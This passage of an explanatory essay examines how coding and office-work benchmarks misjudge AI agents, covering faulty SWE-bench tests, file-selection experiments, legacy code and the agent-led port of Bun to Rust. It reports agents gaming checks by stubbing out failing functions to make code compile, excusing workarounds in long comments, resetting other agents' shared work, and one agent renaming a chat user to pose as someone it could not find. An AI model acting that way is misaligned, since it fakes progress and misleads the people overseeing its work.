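Many faulty problems got through anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 remaining problems, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

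- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required a particular way of writing the solution. One test for the code-checking tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. An agent that fixes the issue but names its function differently fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description didn't mention. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees the description of only one.
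- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, where faulty tests are most likely. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, though the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more with faulty tests. If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

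Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. Narrow tests can therefore reject a correct solution that differs from the expected one, while passing an agent that has seen the answer.

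OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, in July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

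Some of these faults can raise scores, because the tests check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agent review found it in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark, but only roughly 70% would be possible if every broken task were unsolvable. They must have been passing some broken tasks, whether through weak tests, good guesses about what the author wanted, or memory.

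OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a reason to blame the tests when its models fail. But it published examples for SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and it reported faults that make its models look better as well as ones that make them look worse.

### Whether the two errors cancel out

METR had maintainers review 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to check whether good work that fails might offset unusable work that passes in the overall benchmark score. The tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those issues, and correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

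OpenAI's audit, which found faults in more than half its sample, measured something different from METR's review. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests were fair. METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge submissions that had failed, most of them presumably because the code was wrong. METR's 31 submissions were not a random sample either, and came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

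Even OpenAI's figure isn't enough to close the gap METR found. Suppose the agents wrote code as good as a human's for all the faulty problems, the tests rejected all of it, and maintainers would have accepted it as often as human work. That would raise the maintainers' adjusted score by about 16 points, from about 33% to roughly 50%, still below the 58% that passed the tests. More faulty problems outside OpenAI's sample could narrow the gap further, but these assumptions are already very generous.

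### Stricter grading for 2026 models

The newest model METR tested was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The closest thing to a repeat with later models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and specified what would make a solution fit to merge. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score of a solution that passes all the blockers.

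The grading covers much of what SWE-bench leaves out. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, unlike the tests in Greenblatt's asynchronous conversion. Other checks limit which files an agent may change and how much code it may add. A language model adapts some of the tests to fit the agent's code, so that good solutions don't fail over a function's name.

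Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at the launch in June. It scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. The first figure was the most prominent, but together they imply a score of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks. Agents received each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, so they were given more of the relevant standards than the agent in METR's 2025 study.

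In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning was several lines long, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output looks the same today, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but another maintainer might have accepted it. FrontierCode has no scores for human contributors, so it has no figure like METR's 68% to show how strict its criteria are.

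Newer models score higher. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark, according to the benchmark-tracking website LLM Reference. The revised version gives zero to runs that unfairly look up solutions online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, so this score isn't directly comparable with the ones from June.

### What a merge proves

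Agents now submit thousands of real pull requests, but merge rates are hard to interpret, so experiments like METR's are still needed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, including 717 that the researchers read by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and another 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct changes from a person.

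Maintainers also merge work that turns out to be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. Almost nothing at the time of the merge distinguished the agent merges that would need fixing from the rest.

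Speed improvements are a good example because the code's speed can be measured afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that agents had written to improve performance. Eighteen improved it on the main workload, while nine made no significant difference or made it worse. For 17 of the 28 fixes that came with usable tests, those tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them gave the maintainer no evidence that the fix worked.

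Human review is also slow, and some teams now use AI reviewers instead. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. A stricter set of tests had classed 55 of the patches as wrong, although they passed SWE-bench's own tests. Even at its best setting, each model accepted at least 45% of these 55. More reasoning effort seemed to help. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort. But for 32 of the 55, the issue being fixed may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Without those 32 patches, the results no longer supported the researchers' hypotheses about accuracy for any of the three models.

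## How much does it matter who gathers the files?

Benchmark builders decide which files an agent gets, as well as how to grade its work. Someone who turned the sales report into a benchmark task would probably supply the right copy of the program, the month's data and finance's refund rules, and leave out the rest of the shared drive. The agent wouldn't have to work out which copy to trust or where finance keeps its rules, because an expert would already have done that part of the job.

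Most workplace benchmarks give the agent files that someone has already chosen. In GDPval, for example, the professionals who wrote each task also chose its reference files. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that tasks like these are closer to answering questions about a few documents than to office work. SWE-bench is an exception, because its agents get a project's whole codebase and have to find the relevant part.

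### One company, two sets of files

Yining Hua and Levi Lian measured the effect of this preparation in *WorkWorlds*, published in September 2026. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical firm, which they call PharmaCo, from records that a real company donated, and rewrote the material so that nothing matches a real product or person. They set up six jobs at the firm, each with its own access rights. An employee in quality control could see 775 files, only a few of which mattered for any one task.

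Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a supplier's change or assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks had 72 criteria in total for judging whether the finished work was ready for sign-off. Each expert also picked a set of files for every task, using only the company's existing materials, unedited. Each set held 7 to 11 files, about 1% of what the quality-control employee could see.

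The agents were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On each task, each agent had four runs with everything the employee could see and two with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, grading and time limits were the same in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria without being shown which files the agent had received, and human experts agreed with 93.8% of the 240 scores they rechecked.

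| | Everything the employee could see | Files an expert picked |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Evidence found | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when the agent found the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Criteria failed without finding the evidence | 175 of 864 | 63 of 864 |
| Files and records read per run, counting repeats | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The pass rate was 8.7 percentage points higher with the experts' files (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). The difference in how often agents found the evidence was about twice as large, at 17.6 points (10.3 to 24.3). Evidence for a criterion counted as found only if the agent had read a set of sources sufficient to meet it. Seeing the right file name in a list didn't count.

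### Where the points went

Agents that found the evidence passed about equally often in both conditions, so Hua and Lian conclude that the loss came from not finding it. A short calculation shows their reasoning. The overall pass rate is:

a × p + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the share of criteria for which the agents found the evidence, p is the pass rate on those criteria, and q is the pass rate on the rest. With all the employee's files, a was 73%, p was 84% and q was 23%, which gives a pass rate of about 68% overall. If a rises to 90%, as it did with the experts' files, and nothing else changes, the overall pass rate rises to about 78%. The agents scored 77% with the experts' files, so finding the evidence more often is enough to account for the whole gap.

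The calculation assumes that agents would have used the evidence they missed as well as the evidence they found. They may not have, if the hardest evidence to find also belongs to the hardest criteria. The results for individual agents are less tidy too:

| Agent | Pass rate, all files | Pass rate, expert's files | Rise in evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 12.8 points |
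| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 22.3 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained about half as much as Grok from the experts' files, though it should have gained the most if finding the evidence were the only problem. It evidently also had trouble using the evidence. Opus's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7 with the experts' files, which suggests that much of its advantage came from searching. A benchmark that supplies only the relevant files would not measure that part of the advantage.

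Even with only about nine files available, agents failed to read sufficient evidence for nearly 10% of the criteria. Some of these cases may be harmless, because an agent can occasionally meet a criterion in another way. But a folder that small is not hard to search, so agents must sometimes have failed to read material they had available. Kwa and colleagues saw the same behavior in early 2025, when agents guessed at a programming interface before opening its documentation.

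### When the expert picks badly

On one task, which involved defending a validation, agents did worse with the experts' files. Their pass rate fell from 78.7% to 65.7%, although they found the evidence equally often. When they found it, they passed 78.6% of the criteria with the experts' files, compared with 92.9% when they could see everything. Hua and Lian suspect that both experts left out related records that would have helped an agent understand the evidence.

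A check before the runs caught a potentially more serious mistake. For a task on responding to an authority, the second expert's first selection of files omitted a document that all 14 criteria depended on. The expert then added it. Without the check, the task would have been close to impossible, and anyone reading the scores might have blamed the agents.

Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 9.2), which they note is a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. However, much of this change is probably chance. The experts picked identical files for three of the eight tasks, and one of those, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference of any task. The published figures imply that agents passed about 67% of its criteria with the first expert's files and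 80% with the second's.

The average counts every difference as positive, so it would be above zero even if the choice of expert had no effect. Each expert's files produced about 54 scores per task. If those scores were independent, with a pass rate of 77%, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 6.5 points. Scores from the same run aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but it is close enough to the observed 6.6 that the experiment can't show whether the choice of expert mattered once the missing files were in place.

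The main result is better supported. It held when the researchers left out any one task, with differences of 6.4 to 11.8 points. Still, it comes from eight tasks in one company, and the lower end of the interval is one point. The experts' selections were also tiny, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a folder of 50 or 100 files. A larger experiment would be expensive, because this one cost about $18,000, including about $13,000 for the experts. Other researchers can't rerun this one either, because Hua and Lian have not released PharmaCo's records.

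### Benchmarks with more to search

Some benchmarks already make agents look for their materials. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with internal websites and coworkers on chat. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses files that bankers, consultants and lawyers created while working on invented projects. These benchmarks differ from Workspace-Bench and PharmaCo in how much an agent can see and in whether the materials existed before the tasks.

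| Benchmark | What the agent can search | How the builders supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| *TheAgentCompany* | A company's code, documents, project tracker and chat | They described each task, then added any data it needed that the company lacked |
| *APEX-Agents* | One project's files, 166 on average, plus email, chat and a calendar | Experts worked on each project for 5 to 10 days, then wrote tasks from the results |
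| *Workspace-Bench* | One worker's files, about 4,100 on average | They filled AI-designed folders with public documents and AI-written emails, notes and reports, then wrote the tasks |
| *WorkWorlds* | Everything one employee could see, 775 files in some jobs | They rebuilt the company from real records before adding tasks |

A large collection of files can still be artificial. Workspace-Bench has the most files, but software gathered or wrote many of them, and its builders deliberately added redundant folders and ambiguous names. An average APEX-Agents project has 166 files, which came from people doing the work, so their clutter is probably more natural. However, every task in a project gives the agent the same files, whatever the employee's role. APEX-Agents also guarantees that every file a task needs is present, whereas an agent in a real office may search for something that nobody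 wrote down.

Scores on these benchmarks are low, but they don't show that searching is the cause, because none of the three was also run with the search removed. In January 2026, the best model on APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of tasks on a single try. The experts had revised those tasks after seeing what leading models produced, so some of the difficulty is deliberate. In the 2025 version of TheAgentCompany, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.3%, and many of the failures on that benchmark involved awkward websites.

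The records of individual runs are more useful. In TheAgentCompany, one agent asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague named someone on the frontend team, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as finished. Another agent needed to question someone it couldn't find on the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. The models behind these agents are old now, but in both cases the agent gave up on information it could have obtained.

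Workspace-Bench comes closest to separating finding files from using them, because its annotators recorded which files each task required and how those files were connected. Tasks needed 4.7 files on average. Agents were better at identifying the right files than at working out how they were connected, and were especially bad at tracing which version of a document came from which. The best agent met 61% of the grading criteria on a 100-task subset, compared with 80.7% for human experts who could use AI tools. Some agents identified the files and their connections well but still scored poorly, so finding the files is only part of the difficulty.

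### What searching costs by itself

A few experiments have held the task constant and changed only how the agent gets its materials. In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on monitoring industrial equipment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74.6% of tasks when the data was in the prompt and 53.3% when it had to identify and load the right dataset. The 21.3-point drop is much larger than the 8.7-point drop at PharmaCo. But putting the data in the prompt saves the agent from loading it as well as finding it, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

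*OR-Space* (2026) tested six models on business optimisation problems, giving them the same material either as separate files or as one long prompt. The prompt included the irrelevant material too, so the comparison isolates the effect of having to open and handle files. Separate files lowered scores mainly when agents had to write code that ran. There was no such drop on tasks that required an explanation, possibly because the folder structure made it clearer how the documents, data and code fitted together.

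In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of environmental science tasks, adding distracting files caused almost no loss of quality, though agents took 19.6 rounds of work, compared with 15.3 when researchers pointed them to the relevant files. This fits the PharmaCo result, where agents worked about as well among hundreds of files once they had found the right ones.

Files that contradict the right one do more harm. *DuMateBench* added old versions, conflicting values and corrupted copies to the workspace, affecting up to ten files per task. Four agents lost between 9.5 and 20.1 points, while a fifth, DuMate, lost only 1.7. All five ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the differences must come largely from their scaffolds. DuMate shares its name with the benchmark, so its result needs independent confirmation.

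Searching also takes up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their costs across several benchmarks, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026). The researchers rearranged the documents behind *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which asks questions about a large archive of Treasury bulletins. Agents needed 3 to 6 turns of searching per run when the files had readable names and were in a single folder, and 7 to 16 when they had random names and were in nested folders. Random names had helped o1 in METR's scrambled-folder experiment, but only because the original names were misleading.

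Better tools can recover some of the loss. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes an agent that can open the original Treasury files and also search a version converted to text. With GPT-5.4, the agent answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for the best published result from the same model searching the full archive. The agent differed in other ways too, so search may not explain the whole gain.

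## Why are old code and unwritten knowledge hard for agents?

Even a perfect search finds only what someone has written down. When the woman who wrote the sales-report program left, she took her tacit knowledge with her, perhaps including why the program skips one kind of refund and which office depends on an odd-looking column. Her program is now a legacy system, software that an organisation still relies on but finds hard to change because its authors have left, its tools are obsolete, or people are afraid of breaking it. Legacy code often depends on tacit knowledge, but a program written last month can also depend on things that only its author knows.

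### Two groups and one compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, which he called their theory. He considered the program's text and documentation secondary.

His first example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers in group A had written a good one, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B received the full code, the documentation, written discussions of the design, and advice from A. In several major cases, B still proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have ruined its simple structure. Members of A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple changes that fitted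 the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions to it had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that programmers who have the theory can do three things that documents can't fully support: explain which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, justify why each piece is the way it is, and see where a new demand resembles something the program already does. When the team that holds the theory breaks up, the program is dead in Naur's sense, even if it runs for years. The sales-report program is dead in this sense, though it still sends its email on the first of the month. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh.

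In Naur's compiler example, group B overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. This doesn't establish that documents can't convey such knowledge, because people may not absorb everything they receive before they start work. If that is what happened, an agent that rereads the documentation before every change has an advantage over group B. Naur thinks the limit lies in the documents, because no set of rules can capture how a new demand resembles an old one. But language models don't work from explicit rules either, so his argument doesn't settle what they can learn from a program's text.

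### Five minutes for a maintainer, 93 for a contractor

METR's time-horizon paper includes a small test of how much this knowledge matters. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 five recent issues from one of METR's private code repositories. Maintainers marked each solution as they would a pull request, giving 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rethink. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the results have six rows.

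| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8: reweight data in a statistical step | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11: add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

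The 5-to-18-fold slowdown mentioned earlier comes from the four jobs that have both times. The smallest ratio, from issue 8, overstates the contractor's performance because the solution scored only 0.25.

Issue 11 was the simplest job for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write short comments in ten Python files. No model completed it in 30 runs. A maintainer presumably already knew what each file was for, but a newcomer had to work that out for all ten.

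The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the β of 0.86 worked out earlier, the time-horizon curve gives a rough prediction of o1's average success rate on the four jobs, about 80% using the maintainers' times and about 33% using the contractors'. The average of o1's scores was 0.43, though a score that gives partial credit isn't quite the same as a success rate.

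Four jobs are far too few to establish a rule. On two of them, o1 did much better than the contractors' times predict, but it scored zero on the other two, so its average masks large prediction errors in both directions. The contractor for one job also worked on a slightly different version of it. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are little evidence of what agents can do now. The gap between maintainers and contractors is more likely to still hold, since it concerns people.

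Contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, such as DVC (a program for managing data). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. So the time a contractor takes on a task may predict a model's success reasonably well without measuring what makes the task hard for the model.

Because maintainers' knowledge lets them work faster, an agent can save them less time. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark one submission. If reviewing a fix took that long, an agent that always got it right would save 1.5 minutes on an issue the maintainer could fix in five. Easy issues were quicker to mark, so the true saving may be larger, but each failed attempt takes time to review without saving any.

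### Missing explanations and missing parts

METR's repository was recent, and the people who wrote it were still there. In an older system, an agent may have nobody to ask and little to read. Naur tested whether someone had a program's theory by whether they could answer questions about it, and Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* comes close to applying that test to models. Its questions cover 11 large codebases, including mail servers and storage systems, and answering them takes more than a simple look through the files. Scale Labs reports that top models passed about 30% of the questions under the strictest marking, which requires an answer to meet every criterion. By the end of May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 45.4 on the leaderboard.

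These projects are actively maintained, so their code is probably clearer than most legacy code, and their developers can still correct the documentation. An agent would presumably do worse on a program whose comments describe an older version.

A program may also have undeclared dependencies, which are things it needs but its setup instructions don't list, such as a particular version of a library or a file that exists on only one server. Benchmarks usually remove this obstacle before the agent starts. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how software engineers put each project's system packages, build tools and libraries in a container, a self-contained package that runs the same way on any machine, and refined it until the code and its tests ran. The agents therefore started with a working copy, and their scores don't reflect the work of producing one.

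Other systems can't run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. Naur's second example was a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, which its producer adapted to the sensors and displays at each site. A copy without the sensors would run only part of the program. The specialists who installed the program diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code. Other programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the specialists then solved easily.

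SWE-Bench Pro includes a problem only if the reference solution consistently passes its tests inside a container. This excludes systems that can't be tested that way, such as factory controls or a payment system tied to one old machine. Any benchmark that needs repeatable automated scoring will probably exclude them too, so even high scores are weak evidence of how well agents would handle them.

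### COBOL and other rare languages

Much of the software that banks and governments depend on is written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Models have been trained on far less public COBOL than Python, so they have had less chance to learn its conventions.

The results in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that models have a shallow knowledge of COBOL. Models answered questions about COBOL code, some of it from a public program that calculates Medicare payments. Given 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) of material and a list of possible answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 98.4% of the time. Without the list, its accuracy fell to 62.3%, and then to 32.0% when the material grew to 512,000 tokens.

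Removing the answer choices makes any test harder, but scores fell more for COBOL than for Python. The researchers suggest limited training data as a possible cause. However, the models only answered questions after reading half a million tokens once. An agent could also have searched the program for a variable's name, or run it and looked at the result.

Training on more COBOL helps. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes models that researchers adapted using automatically generated COBOL training data. These models substantially outperformed general-purpose models at writing COBOL and at translating between COBOL and Java. Experienced COBOL developers also found them more reliable, especially for modernisation, but stressed that the work still needed human oversight and knowledge of the whole system. A model can't learn from more COBOL training data why one bank's program rounds interest in an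 unusual way.

Agents don't necessarily do well in a programming language just because it is widely used. On SWE-Bench Pro, they generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, which are among the most widely used languages. Scores also varied by project, with every model below 10% on some and certain models above 50% on others.

### Private code

SWE-Bench Pro also allows a comparison between public and private code. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases bought from startups. A third set of 858 tasks is held back for later checks.

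| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Share of public score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 35% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 16% |

The first two rows are from Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The third is from Morph, a coding-tool vendor that credits its figures to Scale. Its public score also appears on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Some published gaps are larger. Deng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones, but those runs probably had different limits on turns and cost, so the pair in the table is a fairer comparison.

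Because there are so few private tasks, each 2025 difference has a margin of error of a little over five points. Opus 4.1's 4.9-point drop could be chance, but GPT-5's 8.2-point drop probably isn't. Muse Spark 1.1 dropped 10 points, with a margin of error of about six. Private code seems to be harder for agents, but the best private score has nearly tripled since September 2025.

Scale AI attributes the drop to code the models have never seen, and memory of public code may well explain part of it. OpenAI reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a rise that faulty tests and memorised solutions make harder to interpret. But the public and private sets also contain different projects, and the private tasks might be harder for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would test models on code written after their training, once while it was private and again after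 it became public and entered their training data.

The comparison shows even less about legacy systems. The private codebases belonged to early-stage startups, so they were probably young. Human experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for every task, because the original commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) were often incomplete or missing. When a test expected a particular function name, the experts supplied the name. The prompt therefore already contained much of what a newcomer would have had to ask a maintainer.

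### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, agents rewrote a large program in another language with far less trouble than these results might suggest. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its command-line program is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to convert Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Both languages are fast, but Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun.

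Sumner has an interest in the result. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can check some of the result, though. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it, with the names of 563 Rust source files.

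Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Zig leaves programmers to track how long each piece of data stays in memory, but the Rust compiler needs this information, so other agents traced it and recorded it in a table. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

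At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed package by package before working through the tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, and says nobody skipped or deleted any.

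He supervised for most of the 11 days, reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. In the first few minutes, agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or reset changes in shared folders. Later, when he told them to make all the packages compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. Some of Bun's tests also use up every network connection on a machine or start around 10,000 processes, so he had to limit memory and processing power, and the machine still crashed several times.

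The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He adds that Bun would never have done that, because all other work would have had to stop.

### What 60,000 tests missed

The port passed every test, but by July Sumner knew of 19 faults it had introduced, all since fixed. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Users may find more.

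Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. When a step is written inside a check that it succeeded, Zig always runs both, but release versions of Rust programs remove the corresponding check and the step inside it. One such check contained the command that added a file to the list Bun watches for changes, so the feature worked in developers' tests but failed for some users.

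Another fault came from a placeholder an agent had left in the code. It had written 64 where the Zig code calculated a larger value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects had. No test used that many names, because there had been no reason to write one under the old limit.

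Changing any legacy system risks breaking behaviour that users rely on but no test covers, and Bun had more tests than most. An agent that changes an old program with 50 tests could pass them all and still break something every week.

### Size, age and the missing check

Bun is strong evidence that size alone doesn't stop agents. The work divided into files and packages, so no agent had to consider the whole program at once. The COBOL questions weren't divided this way, and Gemini's accuracy halved when the amount of material grew. The size of a system probably matters most when a task can't be divided.

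The port doesn't show much about how agents handle old code. Bun was five years old and its creator was directing the work, so the program was still alive in Naur's sense. The agents had to replace the program's text, but the team still held the theory behind it. The new code also follows the old code so closely that Bun's programmers could still find their way around it.

The old program was also a complete specification, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. Naur was concerned with modifications, where many different changes can produce the right behaviour but some wreck the design. A test suite can't show which ones do. Group B's proposals might have passed every test of the compiler, and the damage would have shown only years later.

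By contrast, most attempts at METR's small jobs failed. Those jobs came without a guarantee of automatic checks, and the models didn't know the codebase. The tests may explain why the port went better, but it also had a model about a year and a half newer, an expert in charge and a far larger budget. To separate these causes, someone could repeat a port with the tests hidden from the agents, then again with the tests available and a supervisor who had never seen the program.

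Until then, the lack of a way to check the agent's work looks like a bigger obstacle than the size of the code, at least when the work has to preserve existing behaviour. Age probably matters mainly because the authors, the tools, and any record of which behaviour was deliberate tend to disappear over time. A company with a 30-year-old payroll program and no tests has little reason to expect Sumner's results.

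### Writing the knowledge down

The obvious remedy is to record what the experts know before they leave. Sumner's porting guide is an example of written project instructions. His table of memory lifetimes is a shared record of facts that each agent would otherwise have to rediscover. He had pairs of agents review the table's entries, then checked the guide and the table against each other and read both himself. Without such checks, one agent's mistake in a shared file could mislead all the other agents.

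He didn't run the port without the documents, so how much they helped is unknown. His best evidence comes from changing an instruction. After the agents had started leaving functions empty and writing long comments to excuse workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Both habits stopped within a few hours. There was no control group, but the change was quick and easy to see.

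Instructions don't always work well, as the linting errors in METR's 2025 review of pull requests showed. Sumner relied on enforced limits where asking the agents would not have been enough to protect the machine.

Evidence that supplying a missing fact helps is firmer. For example, GPT-5.2 did better on coding tasks when it could ask for the details that Pu and colleagues had deleted. But the researchers knew which facts each task needed. Someone writing project notes has to guess what a future agent will need, and the most useful facts may be ones the expert considers too obvious to mention.

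The reasons behind past decisions are probably the easiest of Naur's three kinds of knowledge to record. A sentence explaining why the sales report skips one kind of refund would stop an agent from "correcting" the omission. It is much harder to write down how a program should accommodate a demand nobody has made yet, which is the knowledge group B lacked.

Notes also go out of date. If finance changes its refund rule and nobody updates the note, the agent has one more document that contradicts the others. This kind of clutter lowered most agents' scores on DuMateBench. Where possible, recording a decision as a test is safer. If one regional office depends on the odd-looking column, a test that fails when the column disappears will warn the next agent, even if it hasn't read the notes.

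## What changes when the environment moves, mistakes last and requirements interact?

When a test failed during the Bun port, the agents changed the code and ran the tests again. Retrying is harder in a live office. The sales report's database changes every night, nobody can recall the six o'clock email once it is sent, and a fix that works for the finance department can break something else. Money and disk space are also limited. Several of these conditions each add a point to METR's messiness score, and other researchers have tested some of them separately.

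### Facts that go out of date

An agent reads a fact, works for a while and then acts on it. If relevant changes arrive at random, c times an hour on average, and the agent acts t hours after reading, the chance that something has changed in the meantime is:

1 − e^(−c × t)

If the environment changes at random, once every two hours on average, an agent that acts 40 minutes after reading it has a 28% chance of using outdated information. If the agent takes 75 minutes, the chance is 46%. If it checks again two minutes before submitting, the chance falls below 2%.

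Agents often don't check whether anything has changed since they made their plan. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent handles purchase orders while chat messages keep arriving. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to treat these messages as unimportant and carry on with their first plan.

Information can also go out of date within seconds. On a simulated booking site with a moving pop-up, the agent correctly finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

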